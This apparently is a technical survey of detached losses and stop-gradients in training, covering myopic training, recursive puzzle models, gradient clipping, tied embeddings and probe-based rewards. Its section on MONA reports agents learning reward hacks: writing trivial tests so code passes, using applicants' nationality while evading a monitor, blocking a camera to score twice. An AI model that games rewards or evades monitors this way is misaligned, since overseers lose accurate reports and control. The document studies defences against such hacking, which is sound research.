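Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, removed the off-diagonal terms and called the result myopic training. At each position, attention uses earlier tokens by multiplying their representations by two weight matrices, which produce the keys and values. They detach the earlier representations before this multiplication. The later loss still trains the two matrices, so the model learns how to use earlier tokens, but the loss does not train the computation that produced their representations.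 All positions use the same weights, so the program sums the diagonal terms into a single update.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" considers two possible explanations for why the representation at one token often contains information that helps with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature only because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

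Suppose a representation has room for one more feature. Feature u would lower the current loss by 0.10 nats and later losses by 0.05 in total, while feature v would lower them by 0.02 and 0.20. Ordinary training favours v because it lowers the total loss by 0.22 nats, compared with 0.15 for u. Favouring v for its benefit to later tokens is pre-caching. Myopic training favours u because it counts only the current loss. Later losses then fall by 0.05 instead of 0.20, and this incidental benefit from u is a breadcrumb.

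Wu, Morris and Levine call the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training the myopia gap. It measures how much a model gains from pre-caching. They proved that myopic training settles at weights that are best for the current predictions, given the past representations those same weights produce. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which real Transformers don't have, and predictions that depend more on computation at the current position than on computation at earlier positions.

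### A task that requires preparation

To check that Transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu, Morris and Levine built a task that is very hard without it. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The target is

y_n = z_n·[sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n)·x_n

The model only has to copy x_n when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer Transformer can do this easily if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and later positions add up the results in the second. But sin(10x_n) doesn't help predict the target at position n, so the loss at that position doesn't train the model to compute it there. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

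At p = 0.3, the normalised loss was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, while a model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. In the ordinary model, linear probes detected the sine of the current number in the first layer and the sines of the previous ten numbers in the second.

Ordinary training led to pre-caching even when it was rarely useful. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed, because the switch stays off for the next ten positions. The ordinary model still had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

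Multiplication also benefits from preparation. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, an ordinary model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, and a myopic one 26%. In another test, Wu, Morris and Levine padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros. The padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, probably because the model used the extra positions for calculation. For two five-digit numbers, padding to ten digits instead of five reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%. Predicting another zero requires no arithmetic, so myopic training did not reward any at those positions, and the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

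### Ordinary text needs less of it

Wu, Morris and Levine then trained 124M-parameter models with the GPT-2 design on 4.6 million text sequences of 64 tokens each:

| Model | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic training, with past representations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to past representations | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. So most of what the ordinary model uses from earlier tokens consists of breadcrumbs, which are features that earlier positions compute for their own predictions and that also help later ones.

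The gap could be small even if the trade-off is large, with each position giving up a lot of accuracy on its own prediction and later positions gaining slightly more. To test for this, the model in the third row reads the past from a frozen ordinary model, and each position only has to improve its own prediction. It improves on the ordinary model by just 0.02 nats, so the ordinary model was giving up little accuracy at each position to help later ones. Another sign of the trade-off is that the myopic model did better than the ordinary one on the first tokens of a text but fell behind as the text went on.

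To study larger models, Wu, Morris and Levine trained the Pythia family, from 14M to 2.8B parameters, with both methods. From 70M parameters upwards, the gap between the methods grew with model size. However, each run started with a model that had already finished ordinary pretraining, and trained it on only 10 million short sequences. The myopic runs had to adapt networks that may already have relied on pre-caching, so part of the gap could be due to incomplete adaptation.

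How much a model pre-caches depends on more than its size. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained tiny models on simple stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. That 0.76-nat gap more than doubles the perplexity, whereas the 0.12-nat gap in the much larger GPT-2 model raises it by 13%. The two studies used different text and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they contradict any simple rule that small models hardly pre-cache.

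The story models learned simple syntax equally well with both methods. Pre-caching influenced only one of the features studied, which was related to position and to high-level properties of the story, and this influence began partway through training. This suggests that the features a model computes for its current prediction are enough for grammar, but that keeping a whole story coherent also requires features computed for later steps.

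### Signs of planning in larger models

Research on larger models has mostly looked for information about upcoming tokens in already trained models. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models generate series of random samples, and found that their representations at almost every layer could be used to predict future tokens. The predictions were much worse for tokens further ahead. They improved as more information accumulated in the context, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Part of that improvement may have come from the output becoming easier to predict.

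How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared text generated from a formal grammar with a path-finding task. On the grammar, the model's internal computation was informative mainly about the next few tokens. On longer paths, it was informative about much later tokens, which makes sense because a wrong first turn can make the goal unreachable. Similarly, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites work that found that a chess network internally represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead.

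None of these measurements can distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because a probe detects information about the future regardless of why the model computed it. Distinguishing them requires training a comparable model without the later gradients, which is expensive for a large model. The growth up to 2.8B parameters is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

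The tradeoff between preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one is easier to show when designers reward preparation directly. *LightMTP* (2026) studied models trained to predict several future tokens at once, and measured how much next-token accuracy fell for each gain in predicting later tokens. At the scale tested, pushing for better prediction of later tokens eventually made next-token prediction worse. For the same gain, two earlier methods, including DeepSeek's, reduced next-token accuracy about a hundred times as much as the best version of the new method.

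### Iterations that train only the last steps

Some networks work on a problem by applying the same layers many times. Training them end to end takes more memory with each iteration, just as it does with each added layer. The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, avoids this by treating all but the last states as constants.

HRM solves puzzles such as Sudokus with two small networks. The fast one updates a state z_L and the slow one updates a state z_H. An output layer computes the answer from z_H. In the version used in the experiments, each round consists of two cycles, and each cycle runs the fast network twice and the slow one once. Only the last two of these six evaluations, one of each network, receive gradients. The program then compares the answer with the correct one, updates the weights, detaches both states and starts another round from them, for up to 16 rounds per puzzle.

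HRM's justification for skipping the earlier evaluations is that repeated updates should settle at a fixed point, where another update changes nothing. If z* = F(z*, θ), differentiating both sides gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹·∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …)·∂F/∂θ

where J is the derivative of F with respect to the state. The first term is the effect of the weights in the last update, and the others are their effects through earlier updates. HRM keeps only the first term, which is known as the one-step gradient.

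For example, the update z ← 0.5z + θ settles at z = 2θ. The true derivative with respect to θ is 2, while the one-step gradient is 1, which is too small but has the right sign. With 0.9 in place of 0.5, the true derivative is 10 and the one-step gradient is still 1. When z is a vector, the missing terms can also change the gradient's direction.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects that HRM applies this argument after only four evaluations, when the states are unlikely to have settled. Even in HRM's own demonstration with many more evaluations, z_H was still changing at every step. Ren and Liu later also reported violations of the fixed-point assumption, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026).

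### Restoring the gradient through one recursion

Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has a single two-layer network. It keeps a proposed answer y and a working state z. One recursion updates z six times and then y once, which takes seven evaluations of the network. Each round has three recursions. The first two run without gradients, and the third backpropagates through all seven evaluations. TRM therefore still detaches 14 of the 21 evaluations in a round, and everything from earlier rounds.

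Accuracy on a set of extremely hard Sudokus, with only 1,000 puzzles for training, rose from 55.0% with HRM to 87.4% with TRM. But TRM also changed the number of networks, their depth, the number of recursions and several other things. Jolicoeur-Martineau undid the changes one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |
| Two recursions with two updates of z each | 73.7% |
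| Attention instead of a simpler way of mixing positions | 74.7% |
| Four layers and three updates of z | 79.5% |
| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9% |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% |
| HRM's more expensive rule for when to stop a puzzle | 86.1% |

Using the one-step gradient lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than any other change. TRM with the one-step gradient was only 1.5 points better than HRM, which suggests that the other improvements help mainly in combination with the longer gradient path. The table has one result per version, so small differences may be noise, but a difference of 31 points is unlikely to be. However, this result comes from only one kind of puzzle. On mazes, TRM with attention scored 85.3%, compared with 74.5% for HRM, but it is unknown how much of that improvement came from the longer gradient path.

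Jolicoeur-Martineau tried to make the fixed-point assumption more accurate by replacing the recursion with a procedure that searches for a real fixed point, but training slowed down and accuracy on new puzzles fell. Sending gradients through only the last four of the seven evaluations was no better than using all seven. Memory limits how many evaluations the gradients can pass through, since doubling the updates of z from 6 to 12 used up the graphics card's memory. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that TRM's accuracy comes with "non-scalable reasoning depth".

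Stopping the gradient between rounds does much less harm than stopping it within a recursion. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which found that training HRM over several rounds instead of one raised its accuracy on visual puzzles from 19% to 39%, although no gradient passes from one round to the next. The repeated updates within a round added only about three points on those puzzles.

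A likely reason is that each round has its own loss, which compares its answer with the correct one. A partly correct Sudoku lowers that loss and is also a good starting point for the next round. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a critique of HRM, compares HRM's one-step gradient to the training of diffusion models, in which each step also learns to improve its input. The early updates of z within a recursion have no loss of their own. They help only by improving the answer at the end, and without the longer gradient path the network gets no training signal to make them do so.

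### Actions that earn no credit for later rewards

When an agent acts in the world, its program usually can't differentiate through what happens next. Training instead treats each later reward as a number and adds it to the total for the earlier action. It makes the action more likely if the total is high and less likely if it is low. To stop an earlier action from getting credit for later rewards, a designer leaves those rewards out of its total.

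Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this as a defence against reward hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later hack. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at time i to maximise

r_i + γ·r_{i+1} + γ²·r_{i+2} + …

where r is the reward and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

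r_i + a_i

where a_i is the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the action seems useful for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but it learns from the overseer's forecast instead of from what actually happened.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests would earn it a reward of 1.0 immediately and 0.6 for the program, while trivial tests would earn 0.9 and then 1.0, because any program passes them. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is higher, at 1.9 against 1.6. MONA favours thorough tests because only the immediate reward counts towards the test-writing step. The overseer doesn't have to notice that trivial tests make cheating easier, as long as they don't look better than thorough ones.

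Farquhar and colleagues also state this as a theorem about incentives. In their model, an ordinary agent can gain from controlling every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can gain only from controlling the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain from misleading the overseer about the current action.

### Three environments and a failed fourth

In the first environment, which follows the example above, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code. It was rewarded for valid, correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good-quality hidden tests. In ten runs of each method, the MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

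Both methods used the same rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of passing credit back. The setting is somewhat artificial, however. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time, so the model can score higher by using nationality. Ordinary training produced decisions that depended on nationality, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing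 the nationality in an application did not affect its score.

The third environment is a small grid on which the agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents, ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

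Here they also varied how many steps of later reward counted, and longer horizons made hacking more common. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to solve the task reliably. A designer with a poor overseer therefore has to weigh the risk of hacking against the risk of failing the task more carefully.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, gave no result because ordinary training produced no hack for MONA to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried such arrangements and did not keep to them. Ordinary training evidently does not always lead to hacking over several steps, and the three successful environments were designed to make it likely.

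### What the myopic agent can still learn

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. A chatbot that flatters users also earns its reward within a single reply. Designers can make each step smaller and easier to judge, but then they have more steps to judge.

A multi-step hack can also appear by accident if its first step happens to earn a good immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. So a shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower total reward, and there is no theorem showing that it always means less hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones that training searches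 for, which seems reasonable for complicated hacks but less so for short ones. A designer can also bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks by training many myopic agents and keeping the one with the highest total reward, as a later section discusses.

The defence depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried the apparently sensible approach of having a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and using the result as approval for the summary. The decisions again came to depend on nationality. The agent got no credit for its own later action, but the approval still contained the same outcome because it came from the frozen model's decision. They therefore recommend basing approval on whether an action seems good in advance. An overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back as approval recreates ordinary reinforcement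 learning.

MONA's obvious drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned to play that move if it had been trained with MONA.

How much an agent loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect from the next state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best current action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The agent is therefore optimal if the expert is. Both results assume perfect optimisation and an overseer who can accurately score every possible next state. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose strategies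 nobody can judge reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and correct.

### A follow-up with a learned overseer

In the grid environment, the approval was calculated exactly from what a well-behaved agent would achieve. A practical overseer would have to learn its judgements from examples. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

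The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most settings were run only once. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it is unclear whether longer training would have produced a useful agent or one that hacks.

Heath also confirms the original contrast between 91.5% and 0% hacking, but by using the data that Farquhar and colleagues released rather than by training new neural networks. Heath did rerun the simpler version, which calculates the best actions from a table. This work makes the published result easier to check, but it doesn't independently replicate the main comparison.

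### Information that later steps can still use

Stopping credit changes what an earlier step learns to produce, but the later step still receives that output and learns to use it. In the loan environment, the reward for a correct decision trains the second step to use any trace of nationality in the summary, even if nothing trained the first step to put it there. The same kind of leakage occurs when concept scores vary with the input for reasons unrelated to the later loss. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, so its summaries evidently contained little information about nationality that it could use, but MONA's objective did not guarantee this.

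To make a later step work without some information, a designer has to remove that information from the step's input. In the GPT-2 experiment, removing the incentive to prepare for later tokens raised the loss by 0.12 nats, while removing the past representations raised it by 2.05.

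## How a detached loss still changes earlier layers

A stop-gradient only blocks gradients that would pass through it. Within a single training run, a detached loss can still change earlier layers if they share weights with later ones, if the program clips all gradients together, or if it uses the detached score as a reward.

### One weight in two layers

Suppose a two-layer network uses the same weight in both layers:

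h = w·x, and y = w·sg(h)

Suppose two layers share a weight w, so that h = wx and y = wh, and the gradient is stopped at h. With x = 1 and w = 2, h is 2 and y is 4. If the target is 9 and the loss is (y − 9)²/2, the derivative of the loss with respect to y is −5. Without the stop, the derivative of y = w²x with respect to w is 4, so the gradient of the loss is −20. With the stop, backpropagation treats h as the constant 2, so the gradient is −10. The stop removes the part of the gradient that comes from using w in the first layer, but the part that comes from using w in the second layer still changes the shared weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient descent step raises both w and h to 2.1.

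Stopping the gradient here only halves the speed of training. The detached gradient is half the full gradient at every value of w, so training follows the same path and still ends at w = 3, where y = 9.

In other networks, the two parts of the gradient can have opposite signs. Suppose the first layer computes h = 5 − w, the second still computes y = w·sg(h), w is 3 and the target is 6.2. Now h is 2 and y is 6. If h stayed at 2, raising w would raise y, so the detached gradient raises w. But raising w also lowers h, and at w = 3.1 the output has fallen to 5.89. With small steps, training keeps raising w until w = 5 and h = 0, by which time the loss has risen from 0.02 to 19.2. Without the stop, w would fall to about 2.72 and y would reach 6.2. The loss changes the first layer in both cases, but with the stop, the gradient leaves out the effect of that change on h.

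The table of losses and blocks in the first section is therefore correct only if no two blocks share weights. Shared weights need a separate column.

### Embeddings that also score the output

Tied embeddings, where a language model uses one table of vectors both to embed the input tokens and to score the output tokens, are a common case of shared weights. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with the final representation h. If the model gives token v the probability p_v, the output side contributes this gradient to the vector of v:

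(p_v − 1)·h if v is the correct next token, and p_v·h otherwise

A stop in the middle of the model doesn't affect this gradient, which reaches the vector for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, the next token is a different word, and h is (3, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the vector for "cat" moves by (−0.06, 0.02), even if "cat" appears nowhere in the text. The next time "cat" appears, the first layer receives the changed vector.

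Early in training, most of the gradient to the tied embeddings comes from the output side. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trained a tied version of the language model OLMo-1B and recorded the gradient from each side for 1,000 steps. About 70% came from the output side, measured by gradient norm. Stopping the gradient right after the embedding lookup would have removed only the other 30%.

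They also compared a tied table with the separate input and output tables of an untied OLMo-1B. After they fitted a linear map between the tables, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the output table and 0.53 to the input table. The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, so tying was not the only difference between them.

Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients by five to test whether the gradient imbalance was the cause. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input table was 0.222 instead of 0.216, and similarity to the output table was 0.369 instead of 0.384. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one run per setting. If the early 30:70 split had persisted, multiplying by five would have given the input side about two thirds of the signal, yet the table still resembled the output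 table more. The imbalance in gradient norms is probably only part of the explanation.

*AF-Muon* (2026) trained a small model with tied input and output embeddings while removing either the input or the output gradient from the shared table. The model learned much faster with only the output gradient than with only the input gradient, though it did best with both. Detaching the input lookup leaves only the output gradient, so a loss detached in this way can still provide much of the training for the input vectors.

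Separate embedding tables, as in LoPT, avoid the problem, but they take up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that two tables make up 73% of the parameters in the 70M Pythia model but 9% in the 2.8B one. The Qwen3 models use tied embeddings up to 4B parameters and separate ones from 8B.

Modules that predict several tokens ahead can have the same problem. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Token Prediction (MTP)*, each module has its own projection and Transformer block but uses a shared embedding layer and output head. If a designer detaches only the representation that the main model passes to the module, the module's loss still trains the shared embedding layer and output head.

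### Clipping by the total gradient norm

Gradient clipping limits the size of each update so that an unusual batch can't move the weights too far. It computes one norm over the gradients on all weights and, if that norm exceeds a limit, multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm. *AGGC* (2026) describes this as the typical practice for continuing to train a language model after pretraining.

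Suppose a program clips gradients by their total norm, with a limit of 1, and the gradient on the upstream layers has a norm of 1. That gradient alone isn't clipped. Adding a detached head whose gradient has a norm of 10 raises the total norm to √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05, so the program multiplies every gradient by about 0.1. The upstream update shrinks to about a tenth of its size but keeps its direction, even though the head sends no gradient upstream. If the total norm stays below the limit with the head included, clipping doesn't change the upstream update.

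The overall direction of the upstream update can also change over several steps. Suppose the upstream gradient is (1, 0) on one batch and (0, 1) on the next, and the head has a gradient of 10 on the first batch and none on the second. Plain gradient descent then moves the upstream weights along (0.1, 1) instead of (1, 1). Batches on which the detached loss has a large gradient have less influence on the upstream layers.

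Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, measured the effect in small two-player games. A shared network feeds a policy head, which chooses actions, and a value head, which predicts future reward. In one version they detached the value loss from the shared network. They multiplied all rewards by a factor between 0.25 and 4, which leaves the best strategies unchanged but makes the value head's errors larger. With a clipping limit of 0.5, single updates had these gradient norms:

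| Reward factor | Policy loss, shared network | Value loss, shared network | Value loss, value head | Clipping multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.158 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0 | 21.4 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0 | 98.1 | 0.010 |

The value loss had a weight of 0.5, so half of the value head's figure counted towards the clipping limit. The policy gradient on the shared network was almost the same in all three rows before clipping, but afterwards it was about 37 times smaller at the highest reward factor than at the lowest.

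This made little visible difference to behaviour. Hao and colleagues continued training agents that had already learned to cooperate in a trading game. With the gradient stopped, cooperation broke down in 3 of 60 runs at the lowest factor and 4 of 60 at the highest. Without the stop, it broke down in 2 of 60 runs at the lowest factor and all 60 at the highest. The harm came mainly from the direct gradient that the stop removes.

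One likely reason is that these runs used Adam. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradients by a running estimate of their typical size. If clipping makes every gradient ten times smaller, both quantities shrink tenfold and the step stays the same. A sudden change doesn't cancel out this way. If the gradient on a weight has long been 1 and clipping reduces the next one to 0.1, the next step is about 9% smaller with Adam's usual settings. Hao and colleagues point out that Adam keeps separate running averages for each weight, so it can't by itself carry a detached head's gradient to earlier layers.

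Their second game, in which agents have to keep a shared river clean, allows a comparison without clipping. With plain gradient descent and the highest reward factor, cooperation broke down in 11 of 20 runs without the stop and in none of the runs with it. With Adam and clipping, it broke down in every run, including those that had no value head. So the stop removed one cause of failure, but the agents could still fail for other reasons.

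Clipping upstream and downstream weights separately can stop a detached loss from affecting earlier layers through gradient clipping. *AGGC* proposes clipping groups of weights separately to make training more stable, but each group collects one type of weight from across the model, such as all the weights that produce attention queries. Such a group contains both upstream and downstream weights, so it wouldn't isolate the earlier layers from the later ones.

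### A score used as a reward

Reinforcement learning can train a network on a score without differentiating the score. The network that chooses actions is called the policy, and its gradient for one action is

score · ∇ ln(probability of the action)

Suppose there are two actions, each with a probability of 0.5, and their scores are 1 and 0. Let z be the logit of the first action, so that its probability is σ(z). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The average gradient is therefore

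0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25

With a learning rate of 1, z rises from 0 to 0.25, and the first action's probability rises to 56%. No gradient passes through the score, which could have come from a person, so detaching it makes no difference. But z is the output of the whole policy, so backpropagation carries its gradient back through every layer.

Detaching does matter if the score depends on the policy's own weights, for instance because a probe (a small classifier that reads a layer) computes it from the policy's activations. Let π(a) be the probability of action a and s(a) its score. The average score then changes with the weights θ in two ways:

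d/dθ Σ_a π(a)·s(a) = Σ_a s(a)·dπ(a)/dθ + Σ_a π(a)·ds(a)/dθ

The first sum makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the second raises the scores of those actions by changing the activations. Detaching the score removes the second sum and leaves the first, which is 0.25 in the example.

A detached value head also influences the policy in this way. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, the value loss sent no gradient into the shared network, but it did train the value head. The head's predictions helped determine how much credit each action received, and so they scaled the policy's gradient.

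### From the answer to the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and designers often reward only the answer. The reward can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both and because reinforcement learning gives earlier tokens credit for the reward.

To see the effect of shared weights alone, suppose the reasoning and the answer can each be short or long. The model uses a parameter θ for both texts, u only for reasoning and v only for answers. The logit for short reasoning is θ + u, and the logit for a short answer is θ + v. All three parameters start at zero. A short answer gets a reward of 1, a long one gets 0, and the program trains only on the answer. As before, the gradient is 0.25, here for both θ and v. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the answer's logit is 0.5 and the reasoning's is 0.25. The probability of a short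 answer has risen from 50% to 62%, and the probability of short reasoning has risen from 50% to 56%, even though the reward didn't depend on the reasoning's length.

Ordinary fine-tuning provides some evidence of such spillover. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), smaller language models trained on datasets that included non-reasoning tasks became less accurate on complex problems, especially in mathematics. Fine-tuning could also make the written reasoning less faithful, meaning a worse guide to how the model reached its answer. If the training examples contained no written reasoning, these changes must have come through shared weights. According to the paper, measures of faithfulness are still at an early stage. The models it tested are also older ones.

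In reinforcement learning, the reward usually also trains the reasoning directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats a reasoning model as a policy whose actions include the tokens it writes, and notes that a single final reward is the training signal for many tokens. When the answer is correct, training makes every token before it more likely, including those that contributed nothing.

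DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much reasoning can change under such a reward. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning alone. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the rewards for mathematics covered only the correctness of the answer and the format of the output. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between special markers, but didn't depend on the content of that reasoning. As training went on, the responses grew longer and the answers improved, but the text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned several languages, mainly English and Chinese. In the successor, the developers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language.

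R1-Zero could already produce a second language before the reward was applied, and the reward only left mixing unpenalised. The reward trained the reasoning tokens as well, so this case doesn't show how much of the change came through shared weights.

More precise credit can reduce the direct part. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes VinePPO, which restarts the model from a point in its reasoning and generates several continuations. Their average reward is an estimate of the expected reward from that point, and the next token's credit is the final reward minus this estimate. If two of four continuations from just before a decisive step succeed and the final answer is right, that step gets a credit of 0.5. If all four continuations from just after the step succeed, the following token gets no credit. VinePPO did better than standard methods on mathematical problems, but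 it needs many extra continuations.

Even with perfect credit assignment, the reasoning and the answer still share the weights θ, so rewarding the answer can change the reasoning. Giving the answer its own network would remove the shared weights, but the reward would still train the reasoning if the program passed credit back to it. Preventing the reward from changing the reasoning therefore requires both using separate networks and blocking credit from the answer to the reasoning.

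### Probes that read a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) deliberately used probe scores as rewards to train the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Checking facts with a larger model and web search is too expensive to do for every training example, so they used the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label a limited set. They then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

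One probe finds factual claims in a text, and a second estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a response that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is legible and on topic.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text from the model being trained. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, explains that no gradient can flow through the probes because they run on this copy, so the model being trained learns to write text that scores well instead of changing its activations. The usual policy gradient doesn't differentiate the score even without a frozen copy, but the copy keeps a given text's score the same throughout training,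 however that model's activations change.

The policy can still change everything it writes. If a false correction mistakenly gets a high score, training makes the policy more likely to write it, just as with a true correction. The frozen copy doesn't reduce such mistakes, so the result depends on how accurate the probes remain on the policy's new texts.

After 360 training steps, the system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This figure includes help from the probes at run time, when the model wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes chose among them. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

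| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims before any correction | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve what the model writes next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions repair the flagged claims | 13 |

The first part is the clearest evidence that the reward changed the policy, because it requires no probe at run time. The largest part is due less to training, since Goodfire reports that the original model already achieved a 24.9-point reduction from this source when corrections were placed in its text in the same way.

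The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't simply become more cautious. Gemini chose its answers 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original, though accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini also measured the main result, so any consistent errors in its labels would affect both the probes and the evaluation. The researchers checked the labels by hand to limit this risk.

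They then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The probes selected successful corrections about as often as they did with the frozen copy, although this comparison comes from one run. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but add that this might change with more training.

A score based on a network's internal features can also rise without any benefit. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse autoencoder features to score the possible movements of a simulated robot. Choosing the highest-scoring movements raised the score far above that of random choices, but the robot did not succeed more often, even though the features had been related to success in a small pilot. The test involved no training, so the problem lay in the score itself.

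### What to check before calling a loss detached

The following checks apply to a single training run. Choosing between finished models by their scores is a separate route.

- Backpropagate the detached loss alone and look at the gradient on every upstream weight. Each one should be exactly zero. Looking at activations isn't enough, because in the one-weight network the gradient on h is zero while the gradient on w is −10.
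- List the weights that appear on both sides of the cut, especially embeddings and output layers. Give each side its own copy, or also detach the shared weights where the detached loss uses them.
- Record the clipping multiplier with and without the detached loss. If it differs, clip the two sides separately.
- On a fixed dataset, repeat a short run with the detached loss multiplied by ten and everything else unchanged, including the random seed. The upstream weights should come out the same. One step with a newly started Adam can't reveal clipping, because Adam's first step has nearly the same size whatever the size of the gradient.
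- Follow the loss's outputs as well as its gradients. If a prediction or score helps to set a reward, the credit for an action or the weight of a training example, it still trains the network.
- If a network computes the reward, check which weights it uses and whether anyone updates them during training. A copy that regularly takes over the policy's new weights no longer gives the same text a fixed score.

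## Influence through model selection and training data

A detached loss can also change earlier layers without taking part in any gradient calculation. People may use the loss to decide which trained network to keep, or the network's predictions may change the data it later trains on.

### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for an unwanted behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve performance, whether or not training would lead to it. The incentive is revealed if a learner with ample capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still fail to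 act on a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

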